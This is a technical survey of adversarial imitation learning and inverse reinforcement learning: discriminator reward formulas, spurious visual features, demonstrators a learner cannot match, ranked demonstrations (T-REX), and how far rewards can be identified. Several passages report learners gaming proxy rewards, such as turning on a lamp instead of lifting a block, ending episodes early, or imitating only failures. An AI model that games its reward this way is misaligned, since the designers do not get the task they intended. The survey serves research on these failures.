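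Chirra and colleagues found that values of x near −2 came from nearly random behaviour. GAIL gives a step with x near −2 18% of the reward it gives a perfectly matched step, and the discovered formula gives less than 1%.

On Space Invaders, the new formula cut the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised the return by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the original four. It also beat the original formulas on two other games, Asterix and Breakout, and had the highest mean score on five simulated robots, although AIRL's median was slightly higher. The advantage depends on how the discriminator is regularised. Averaged over the three games, the new formula beat GAIL with three of the five regularisation methods and lost with the other two.

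Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to the formula's bounded range and its shape. When they tested its two factors separately, neither did as well as their product on Space Invaders. Each factor also lies between 0 and 1, so the shape matters.

Other results from Chirra and colleagues suggest that the reward's sign mattered at least as much. The robots had fixed episodes of 1,000 steps, but the games ended when the player lost. The researchers also tried three formulas derived from other divergences, all of which give a negative reward in states the learner visits more often than the expert. All three scored about zero on the games Asterix and Breakout, but on the Walker2d robot two of them scored 0.98 and 0.91, close to the discovered formula's 0.95. The researchers suspect that negative rewards made agents trained with AIRL and log D end their games early.

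They repeated the search on Space Invaders, ran another on Breakout, and listed the five best formulas from each of the three searches. Thirteen of the fifteen can never be negative, and the other two never fall below −0.04. In both games, a player that survives longer can score more points. The searches may therefore have rediscovered the survival bonus along with a better shape.

None of the eight test tasks calls for finishing quickly, so the experiments don't show how well the formula would work on a task like the robot arm's. The earlier example with a start, a halfway point and a goal gives some reason to doubt that it would work well. With the same discriminator outputs, the discovered formula gives a reward of 0.78 for the direct route and 1.01 for the detour.

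## Discriminators that pick up details irrelevant to the task

Even when a reward formula suits the task, it depends on the discriminator's output, which can reflect details irrelevant to the task. The discriminator learns to tell expert data from learner data using any difference that helps, such as the brightness of the room, the background, or where an object happened to lie when a recording began. If the learner can remove such a difference, it earns a higher reward for doing so, whether or not this helps with the task. If it can't, nearly everything it does earns the same low reward.

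### A lamp and a block

Suppose a robot learns from camera images to lift a block. The block is in the air in 80% of the expert's frames and 20% of the learner's. A lamp that has no effect on the lifting is on in every expert frame and off in every learner frame.

If the discriminator uses only the block, it outputs D = 0.8 when the block is lifted and 0.2 otherwise, and it classifies 80% of frames correctly. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is then 1.61 for lifting and 0.22 for not lifting. But a discriminator that uses the lamp can classify every frame correctly. A perfect one would output 0 for every dim frame, so the reward would be zero whatever the robot did with the block.

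A real network doesn't reach exactly 0. Suppose it still takes the block into account, but adds 7 to the log-odds that a frame is the expert's when the lamp is on and subtracts 7 when it is off:

| Frame | Reward, block only | Reward, block and lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp off, block lifted | 1.61 | 0.0036 |
| Lamp off, block on table | 0.22 | 0.0002 |
| Lamp on, block lifted | 1.61 | 8.39 |
| Lamp on, block on table | 0.22 | 5.62 |

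If the robot can't reach the lamp, only the first two rows matter. Lifting the block still earns more, but the advantage is about 400 times smaller than before, and rescaling the rewards to enlarge it would also magnify the discriminator's errors. If the robot can reach the switch, it earns 5.62 a step for turning on the lamp and ignoring the block. This behaviour is temporary, because once the lamp is always on, the discriminator can't use it to tell the robot's data from the expert's, and the block affects the reward again.

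AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), is the log-odds, so it would keep the full advantage for lifting in this example. But once the lamp separates the data, the discriminator makes almost no errors, so training does little to teach it about the block. The rewards would also be about −6 and −8 a step, which favours ending the episode early.

The problem gets worse as the learner improves. When the learner lifts the block in 70% of its frames, a discriminator that uses only the block classifies just 55% of frames correctly, while one that uses the lamp still classifies all of them correctly. The expert and the learner also have no image in common, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their images stays at its maximum even if the learner lifts exactly as the expert does. The return could therefore improve without any change in the divergence, unlike on Walker2d, where the divergence improved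 but the return did not.

### Memorised block positions

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed that this happens in practice. They used two simulated robot arms, which had to lift a block, stack objects or insert one block into another. People demonstrated each task 100 times by remote control, and the discriminator received camera images but not the expert's actions. The true reward, used only for evaluation, was 1 for each step in which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

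Ordinary GAIL could at best lift a lone block, and it failed when two blocks irrelevant to the task were added. The discriminator had memorised the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could identify an expert episode from the layout of the table. Two further tests support this explanation. GAIL did much better when the learner's training episodes started from the layouts in the demonstrations, and the discriminator classified the expert's frames as the learner's on 25 demonstrations it had not trained on.

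Their method, TRAIL, adds a constraint. The designer picks two sets of frames, one from the expert and one from the learner, that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm has done anything useful. The discriminator then maximises:

G(expert, learner) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] × G(expert's early frames, learner's early frames)

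G is the usual GAIL objective, the sum of log D over expert frames and log(1 − D) over learner frames. The constraint term is active only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and it trains the discriminator to misclassify them. A discriminator that relies on the table layout classifies early frames well, so the constraint trains it to stop relying on the layout.

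TRAIL also restarts an episode when a run of high discriminator scores suggests that the learner is succeeding. This keeps successful frames rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator can keep using success to identify the expert. The table compares TRAIL with a version of GAIL that has this early stopping but no constraint. It shows each method's best average reward in the first 12 hours of training, with and without data augmentation (random changes to the images' colours, brightness and framing).

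| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL, early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift, extra blocks | GAIL, early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift, extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

A score of 180 means the robot held up the block for 90% of the steps on average, so the scores are not success rates. When there were extra blocks, the constraint was decisive only in combination with augmentation. TRAIL without augmentation scored lower there than GAIL with augmentation.

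Żołna and colleagues also tested the extreme case of a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame. On the plain lifting task, the learner still got about half of TRAIL's score, probably because its replay buffer contained the demonstrations, so the critic could learn that expert states were valuable, much as in Wu and Choudhury's ERB. With the extra blocks, the learner scored less than 5. Partial success at a simple task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything relevant.

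### Lighting, colour and backgrounds in video

Later work on images has mostly dealt with differences that the learner cannot remove. In *SeMAIL* (2023), the expert and the learner ran the same simulated task in front of different video backgrounds. The discriminator of an earlier method, V-MAIL, gave the learner's behaviour a near-zero probability of being the expert's, so the learner got almost no positive signal. SeMAIL passes only task-relevant information to the discriminator, and the probability rose to about 0.5.

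*Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2024) reports a test in which the expert's videos differed from the learner's only in brightness. Three earlier methods scored 65, 28 and 18, although two of them trained on images with randomly altered brightness. The new method, C-LAIfO, scored 895. It uses the same alterations but adds a contrastive loss. This loss trains the network to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same video clip and dissimilar ones for different clips. Both the discriminator and the policy use these representations.

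The augmentations had to suit the mismatch. C-LAIfO struggled even in the easier test setting when the researchers varied colour and geometry as well as brightness, or when they used no augmentation.

The method in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) instead removes appearance from the input. It compares two consecutive frames and sets each pixel to +1 if the logarithm of its brightness rose by more than a threshold, −1 if it fell by more than the threshold, and 0 otherwise. If a lamp doubles the brightness of both frames, both logarithms rise by log 2 and their difference stays the same. With all the paper's visual mismatches combined, this method scored 898 and C-LAIfO scored 203. When only the floor changed, the scores were 603 and 123.

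Part of that advantage may be speed, because Ramazzina and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps, whereas C-LAIfO had reached 509 on its own combined test after two million. On a simulated door-opening task with changed lighting, C-LAIfO did better, with 150 against 111. The older methods in the comparison mostly failed. So by 2025, specialised methods could cope with a change of floor or background in simulation, but ordinary adversarial imitation from video still couldn't.

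### Differences in a robot's own measurements

The problem also occurs without images. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains legged robots on recorded human movement, which a program first maps onto the robot's body. This mapping can make the feet slide or sink into the ground. A discriminator can recognise the recordings by these faults, which no real robot could reproduce.

PDM changes the expert data. One policy learns to follow the recordings in the simulator, and a second policy learns to match the first, so all the discriminator's data comes from a robot that obeys the simulator's physics. The paper compares PDM with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a common method related to GAIL that compares short pieces of movement. It measures the gap between the discriminator's average log-odds on expert data and on learner data, which equals forward KL plus reverse KL if the discriminator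 is ideal. PDM had the smallest gap on all 12 movements tested, but it followed the recording more accurately than AMP on only seven. The gaps are only roughly comparable because each method has its own discriminator.

A test within PDM gives clearer evidence that the least distinguishable data are not always the best to learn from. Zhang and colleagues added different amounts of random noise to the actions of a trained expert policy. Without noise, the discriminator relied heavily on a few features. It was worst at separating the two policies when the expert's noise level was 0.05, the same as the learner's, but the learner followed the recording most accurately when the expert's noise level was 0.03.

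They also varied how much of the expert policy's own reward came from matching the learner. When all of it did, the two policies came to match each other, but neither could do the task. The discriminator's reward stayed at about 0.69, its value when the discriminator can't tell the two policies' data apart.

Another approach is to withhold the misleading measurements. In Das, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators*, a four-legged robot with an arm learns to push a shopping cart. It receives a hand-written task reward and a discriminator reward for moving like a policy that had learned to walk without a cart. All versions did well in the simulator they trained in. The table shows how often the robot lasted the episode in a different simulator:

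| What the discriminator received | Survival |
|---|---|
| Base and leg motion | 94.4% |
| Whole body, including the arm | 31.6% |
| No discriminator | 63.6% |

Imitating the whole body was worse than not imitating at all, because the robot copied arm positions that made it lose its grip on the cart.

It can be hard to tell which difference a discriminator has used. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a two-player table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator always gave closer positions more expert-like scores, which is sensible. But its output, D, ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the agent played badly. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the learner nearly always used its maximum of 1.0, so they suggest, without treating it as established,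 that the discriminator may have relied on the size of the actions. It can't have made full use of such an obvious difference, because it was right only 55 to 60% of the time during training. This may be because they froze it whenever it became too accurate on the learner's data.

### What the designer has to know already

Most of these remedies rely on someone knowing what is irrelevant. Das and colleagues knew that the legs mattered and the arm positions didn't. Giammarino and colleagues acknowledge that C-LAIfO needs augmentations designed for the mismatch. Ramazzina and colleagues assume that motion matters and appearance doesn't, and note that their method is limited where appearance is important. Appearance would matter, for example, if a robot were told to lift the red block and leave the blue and green ones.

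Żołna and colleagues conclude that TRAIL needs no knowledge of the spurious associations, but they also write that it improves on GAIL whenever the designer knows that some aspect of the data is irrelevant. Both statements are defensible, because the designer doesn't have to list the irrelevant features but does have to know where to find frames that contain only those features. Early frames would be a poor choice if the expert's starting position were part of the skill, and they can't reveal a difference that appears only later in the episode.

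General regularisation seems to avoid the objection, because it limits the discriminator without targeting any particular feature. Orsini and colleagues found that it helped on harder tasks but made little or no difference on the four easiest simulated robots, including Walker2d. Human demonstrations needed more regularisation, smaller discriminators and slower training. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, worked best overall.

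But these experiments used the robot's measurements, not images. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation on images, and it still failed with extra blocks. They argue that a discriminator must be able to detect block positions to give a useful reward, and a general penalty doesn't distinguish the relevant blocks from the irrelevant ones. A strong penalty could even make the problem worse, because the irrelevant feature is often simpler.

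More demonstrations would solve only part of the problem. With enough of them, the expert's table layouts would cover the same range as the learner's, and memorising them would no longer help the discriminator. But if the lamp is on in every demonstration, more recordings in the same room would only repeat that pattern, so they would not show whether the light is part of the goal.

The remedies are still useful despite this objection, because they can require much less knowledge than a reward function does. One rule about the first ten frames worked for all the arm tasks that Żołna and colleagues tried, and it contains no information about how to stack or insert a block.

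Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested Robometer, a reward model that estimates a robot's progress from video. Robometer isn't an adversarial discriminator, but it also picked up details irrelevant to the task. On a cup-stacking task where some cups were already stacked at the start, it estimated about 50% progress before the robot had moved any. In the authors' words, it "rewards the scene rather than the task". Training a real robot on this reward cut its successes from nine in 20 trials to one in 20.

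They then retrained the model on failed attempts, in which the scene looks right but the task isn't done. Average success over three tasks rose from 40% with the original model to between 60% and 73%, depending on where the failures came from. With more of some kinds of failure data, the model became worse at ranking attempts, although longer training may have been the cause. Each failed attempt had a score for how much of the task it had completed. People assigned most of these scores, and a program computed the scores for simulated failures from milestones defined for each task. The correction therefore depended on information about the goal that the successful demonstrations alone had not supplied.

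## Demonstrators that the learner cannot match or should not match

Some differences between the expert and the learner matter to the task, but the learner can't remove them. Its motors may be weaker, or its policy may be too simple to represent what the expert does. The smallest divergence it can reach is then above zero, and minimising forward KL may produce quite a different policy from minimising reverse KL, so the choice of divergence can determine which mistakes the learner makes.

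### A tree in the path

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an expert who avoids a tree by passing it on the left or the right equally often. The learner's policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve) of fixed width, which can be centred anywhere but has only one peak.

The distances here are invented. The expert passes about 1 metre to either side of the tree's centre, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and anyone within 0.4 metres of the centre hits the tree. The learner's curve also has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its only choice is μ, the position of the peak. Because the expert's two peaks barely overlap, forward KL comes to:

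forward KL = (1 + μ²) / (2 × 0.2²) − log 2

This is smallest when μ is 0, the middle of the tree.

| Learner aims | Hits the tree | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the middle | 95% | 11.8 | 9.1 | 1.34 |
| 1 metre to the right | 0.1% | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Forward KL here depends on the average squared distance between the expert's positions and the learner's peak. If the learner aims at the middle, the expert is always about 1 metre away, so the average squared distance is about 1. If the learner aims to the right, the expert is close by half the time and 2 metres away the other half, so the average squared distance is about 2. Reverse KL is only log 2, or about 0.69, when the learner aims to the right, because the expert's density there is half the learner's and there is no penalty for never going left.

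If the learner could also widen its curve, minimising forward KL would still centre the curve on the tree, with a standard deviation of 1.02 metres. Forward KL would fall to 0.94, and the learner would hit the tree less often, but still about 30% of the time.

Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL for demonstrations like these. In one of their test problems, the learner makes a single choice among actions a, b and c. The expert picks a or b equally often and never picks c. One available policy always picks a. Another, mixed policy picks a and b with probability ε each, and c otherwise. Forward KL is infinite for a policy that never picks b, so it favours the mixed policy even when ε is 1% and that policy picks c 98% of the time. Reverse KL favours the policy that always picks a, unless the mixed policy never picks c. Ke and colleagues also note that Jensen-Shannon can favour either policy,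 and here it favours the mixed one when c's share is below one half.

Reverse KL isn't always the safer choice. In the earlier three-state example, it favoured the learner that neglected state B, which is disastrous if only B gives a reward. *f-GAIL* (2020) learns which f-divergence to use. But demonstrations can show only that the expert avoids the middle, not how bad a collision would be.

The evidence from simulated robots is weaker. The reverse KL method that Ke and colleagues tested reached higher final returns than GAIL on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and about the same on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. But the expert was a trained program with only one way of moving, so these tests involved no choice between left and right. Ke and colleagues also had to mix some of the true reward into training before either method converged reliably.

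### A robot that copies only the failures

*Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital from Paul Christiano's AI control blog, gives an example in which the closest imitation is worthless. A person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds, but the pile collapses in 5% of trials. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Christiano argues that under many natural definitions, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time.

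Suppose that fast success, slow success and failure are three distinct outcomes. Then the argument is easy to check:

| | Always stacks slowly | Always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 0% |
| Best discriminator's accuracy | 100% | 97.5% |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| Reverse KL | infinite | 3.0 |

Forward KL is infinite for every policy because the robot never stacks quickly. If every policy had the same tiny chance of stacking quickly, forward KL would also be lowest for the robot that otherwise always fails, but only 0.15 nats lower than for one that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time. Reverse KL, which steered the learner away from the tree, pushes the robot most strongly towards failure here.

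Christiano is interested in imitation because of its safety. An exact copy "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes. An inexact copy has no such guarantee, because its behaviour depends on how training approximates a target it can't reach. The guarantee would also be undesirable for the robot, because it would rule out stacking blocks slowly, which the person never does. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation of humans against several arguments that it could lead to extinction, including one of Christiano's, but not the one discussed here.

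The limit may be temporary. If the robot stacks slowly because its network is too small or it has too little data, a larger network or more data could let it match the person. Neither would help a robot with slow motors, and people may use a system long before it can imitate a person exactly.

Another reply is to change the measure of distance. Suppose a designer puts fast and slow success 1 unit apart, and failure 10 units from either. The Wasserstein distance to the person's outcomes is then 1.45 for the robot that always stacks slowly and 9.5 for the one that always fails. This works because the designer knows that a finished stack matters more than speed. It is much harder to define a suitable distance between, say, two written answers to a question.

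A designer could also change the demonstrations. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes a game in which an evaluator guesses whether each attempt came from the person or the AI system. The system tries to pass for the person. The person always completes the task but otherwise tries to pass for the system, which here would mean stacking the blocks slowly. The scheme works only if the evaluator can learn to tell success from failure, and only for tasks that the person and the system can do in a similar way. It would fail for movement if the person could only walk and the robot could only crawl. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* adds that researchers already do something similar when they choose tasks and methods that available systems can imitate.

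Christiano says the most obvious response is to maximise something instead of imitating, such as a reward from IRL or a human rater's score. But IRL helps only if the learned reward values the finished stack and not the person's way of building it. GAIL's reward would not meet this condition. An ideal discriminator gives slow stacking D = 0, and therefore a reward of zero, because it never appears in the demonstrations. A robot that always fails still gets a reward of about 0.05 each time, because the demonstrations include failures.

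### Looking for the best policy the learner can carry out

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory for learners that can't reproduce the expert's behaviour. For example, a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a robot's body differs from a person's. More effort can reduce errors from scarce data or imperfect training, but not the error from this mismatch.

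Their first algorithm, STILE, picks the available policy whose state-action distribution is closest to the demonstrations, judged by the functions that best separate pairs of policies. With rewards between 0 and 1, its guarantee is:

return gap ≤ 3 / (1 − γ) × min Σ |p − q| + a term that shrinks with more data

The minimum is over the policies available to the learner. The sum is twice the total variation distance, so if the best available policy is 0.05 from the expert in total variation, the first term still allows a loss of 30% of the largest possible return. STILE also requires knowledge of how the environment works and a comparison of every pair of policies. A thousand policies make about 500,000 pairs, and the method is infeasible for neural networks.

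No algorithm can avoid heavy computation in every case, according to a theorem of Jia and colleagues that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite. Even a learner that can query how good each action would be for the expert may need a number of queries proportional to the number of available policies, which can grow exponentially with episode length.

An efficient method therefore needs a further assumption, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose one called approximate policy completeness. Take the states the expert visits, and compare the largest improvement that any choice of actions could bring with the largest that one of the learner's policies could bring. The difference, in the worst case over current policies and candidate rewards, is ε_Π. With unlimited demonstrations, their algorithm GUITAR satisfies:

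return gap ≤ H × ε_Π + H² × ε + H × √(log|R| / n)

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the error of the inner reinforcement learning, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of reward updates. More computation reduces the second and third terms but not the first.

The paper calls a policy class approximately complete when ε_Π is below some constant. But each step's reward is at most 1, so when ε_Π is 1, the guarantee's first term already equals the largest possible return. The guarantee is useful only when ε_Π is well below 1. However, the learner doesn't have to copy the expert's actions if it can gain about as much reward by other means.

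The theory also affects where the learner should start practising. Swamy and colleagues' faster methods start the learner from states in the demonstrations. This wastes effort if the learner can't reach those states by itself. For example, a humanoid might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not get to that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend starting from states that the learner would visit under a good policy it can carry out. Recordings of the same robot doing the task less well could supply such states.

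One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert reached the goal through the top corridor and earned a reward of 1. In the learner's maze, a block closed that corridor, so the learner could reach the goal only through the bottom one, for a reward of 0.9. The experiment compared three versions of IRL that differed only in where the learner started. The first used the usual starting states, the second used states from the expert's route, and the third used states from a policy that solved the blocked maze. Only the third version learned to reach the goal.

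This result depends heavily on what the researchers already knew about the task. To get the starting states for the third version, they first trained a policy on the blocked maze by reinforcement learning, so they already had a solution. They also had to know which differences to ignore, as in the earlier example with the lamp and the block. The two routes differ in y and reaching the goal depends on x, so the researchers gave the discriminator in all three versions only the robot's x-position. A discriminator that also received y could have told the routes apart everywhere except at the start and the goal, and would probably have penalised the only route open to the learner.

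In another test, the learner's body differed from the expert's. The ant-like learner, for example, had 38% larger leg segments and different joint ranges. IRL learned faster when it started from states visited by a policy, again trained for the learner's own body, than when it started from the usual position. Behavioural cloning did poorly.

### Ranked demonstrations and T-REX

Sometimes the learner can match the demonstrator but shouldn't. A learner that matches perfectly gets the same return as the demonstrator, including the losses from every mistake. If the robot could stack blocks as fast as the person, a perfect imitator would still drop 5% of its piles. A robot that never dropped any would count as a worse match, with a reverse KL of 0.05 and an infinite forward KL.

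Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried to get past this limit with a method called T-REX. It needs several demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, and learns a reward that explains the ranking. For a clip i from a worse demonstration and a clip j from a better one, the learned reward gives totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ. The model's probability that j is better is:

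P = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Training minimises −log P. If the predicted rewards total 4 for the better clip and 2 for the worse one, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; with the totals swapped, P is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained the reward on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips. They then held it fixed and trained a policy on it with ordinary reinforcement learning. T-REX does not train the policy to match the demonstrations, so the demonstrator's return does not limit the policy's return.

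Suppose three demonstrations show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, ranked from worst to best. A reward equal to speed explains the ranking and would encourage the robot to run at 4 metres per second. A reward that rises up to 3 metres per second and then falls explains the ranking equally well, so whether the robot outperforms the demonstrations depends on how the reward network extrapolates.

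On eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. The results below are from 2019 and are best averages over three seeds:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
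| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored nothing in Hero. GAIL never beat the best demonstration, although all of its demonstrations came from the agent that produced that one. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX travelled farther than the best demonstration at every level of demonstrator skill tested. On Ant, it travelled less far than the best demonstration when it learned from the better of two sets of demonstrations. The policies for these robots were also trained with the true penalty for large torques.

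The Q\*bert result is almost the reverse of the Walker2d anomaly. The learned reward predicted the true score poorly beyond the demonstrations, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

Part of the success on Atari may come from a survival bonus like the one in GAIL's reward. Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so each extra step adds to the total. For all the games except Enduro, they also chose pairs of clips in which the clip from the better demonstration never started earlier than the other, partly to make the reward rise as the game progresses. Both choices favour staying alive, which usually helps in these games, and they would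 also account for the long games of Pong.

These tests ranked the demonstrations by their true scores, but T-REX also worked with less accurate rankings. On Hopper, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. Paid online workers who compared videos of the Atari demonstrations ranked between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and with their rankings T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For the robots, ranking the demonstrations by how long the demonstrator had trained worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. With demonstrations from human novices, ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games.

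Later work has used the same idea with rankings based on other scores. *SLOT-V* (2022) adapted T-REX to robot arms whose movements should make their goal clear to an observer, and ranked the demonstrations by a legibility score.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues discuss T-REX alongside later methods that learn rewards from imperfect data, including a 2024 method by Poiani and colleagues for suboptimal experts. They note that these methods make stronger assumptions about the data than GUITAR does. GUITAR uses imperfect data only to choose starting states, which requires no ranking. But it still learns its reward by comparing the learner with the expert, so its goal is to equal the expert's return, not exceed it.

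## Rewards that explain the demonstrations and fail the task

T-REX's results depended on how its reward extrapolated, because several rewards explained the same ranking. Unranked demonstrations constrain the reward even less. A reward can explain all of the expert's behaviour and train a learner to reproduce it, yet still describe the task wrongly. The mistake may stay hidden until someone changes the environment or trains a new policy on that reward.

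### Many rewards, one behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set always includes a constant reward. If every step earns 1 and every episode has the same length, all policies get the same return, so every policy, including the expert's, is optimal.

Less trivial rewards belong to the set too. Ni and colleagues describe a standard way to build them from the true reward r, using any function Φ of the state:

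r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so over a long episode their discounted sum comes to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal.

A reward that explains the demonstrations can fail the task when the environment changes. Suppose an expert at a junction always turns left because the goal lies that way. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal explains this behaviour, and so does a reward of 1 for turning left. If a barrier later blocks the left-hand corridor, a learner with the first reward looks for another route, while one with the second still turns left and is blocked.

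An algorithm has to pick one of the rewards that explain the demonstrations. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell proposed picking one under which the expert outperforms every alternative policy by a margin. This excludes the constant reward, under which all policies perform equally well. But preferring a wide margin is a convention for choosing among rewards, and it provides no new evidence about the task.

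### Separating goals from mistakes

So far the expert has been optimal under some reward, but people also make systematic errors, which add a second kind of ambiguity. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student plans well might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them, while one who knows that people underestimate how long work takes would conclude that the student wanted to finish on time.

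Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't identify the true reward in such cases. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows the policy perfectly, every reward function is compatible with it, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

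The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. But three absurd explanations take very little to describe once the policy is known:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces this policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever this policy does, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever this policy does, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

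Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of human goals and biases would be more complex than these. This part of the argument is less secure than the proof, because a sensible account could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. Reasoning like theirs would count against using simplicity to separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions.

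Another difficulty remains despite this objection. For any sensible explanation of the person's behaviour, there is another of about the same complexity in which the person has exactly the opposite goals and plans perversely. Assuming that people mostly act for their goals rather than against them would rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no amount of observation can supply them. Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help either.

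Without any such assumption, the loss can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that for any policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if the machine chooses once between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. A machine that flips a coin can still lose 1 on average, and no other policy has a better worst case.

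### How far modest assumptions go

Shah and colleagues tested whether weaker assumptions than optimality are enough to infer the reward. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions: that the demonstrator is close to optimal, or that the observer knows the true reward in some of the tasks.

The tasks were random mazes on a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The 12 simulated demonstrators included an optimal one and others that were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, or gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the 12 also chose their actions noisily. A neural network served as the planner. In the near-optimal version, the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and the program then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

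Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also tested how well each inferred planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

| Assumption | True reward, all demonstrators | True reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
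|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Demonstrator is noisily optimal | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Some rewards are known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner starts near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner starts untrained | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row predicted actions best but inferred by far the worst reward, so prediction accuracy would have been a misleading way to choose a method for recovering the goal. This probably happened because training adjusted the planner and the reward to fit each other. Together they reproduced the behaviour, but the reward was almost useless to a correct planner.

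The two versions with modest assumptions did well on average, so the impossibility proof doesn't make reward inference hopeless. But the neural planner reduced performance. With an exact planner and the correct assumption that the demonstrator was optimal, the inferred reward led to 98.1% of the maximum return. The same method achieved only 8.7% when the demonstrator chose noisily. Shah and colleagues tested only simulated demonstrators, and they call the assumption that biases stay the same across tasks very strong.

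Reward inference can also fail because its model of the demonstrator is wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, but only through a rather contrived construction. Under further assumptions, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, and in the paper's experiments better models consistently gave better rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inference goes wrong.

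### When a reward counts as aligned with a task

For many purposes, a designer doesn't need the true reward. A reward is good enough if training on it produces a policy that does the job. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, turn this into a definition. They treat a task as a test that each policy passes or fails, such as reaching a target with a probability above 90%. A reward function is aligned with the task if its returns contain two bands:

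- a success band, which extends up to the highest return possible under that reward, and in which every policy passes;
- a failure band, which lies wholly below the success band, and in which every policy fails.

Policies between the bands may pass or fail. An aligned reward can therefore rank many pairs of policies incorrectly, as long as every policy it ranks near the top passes.

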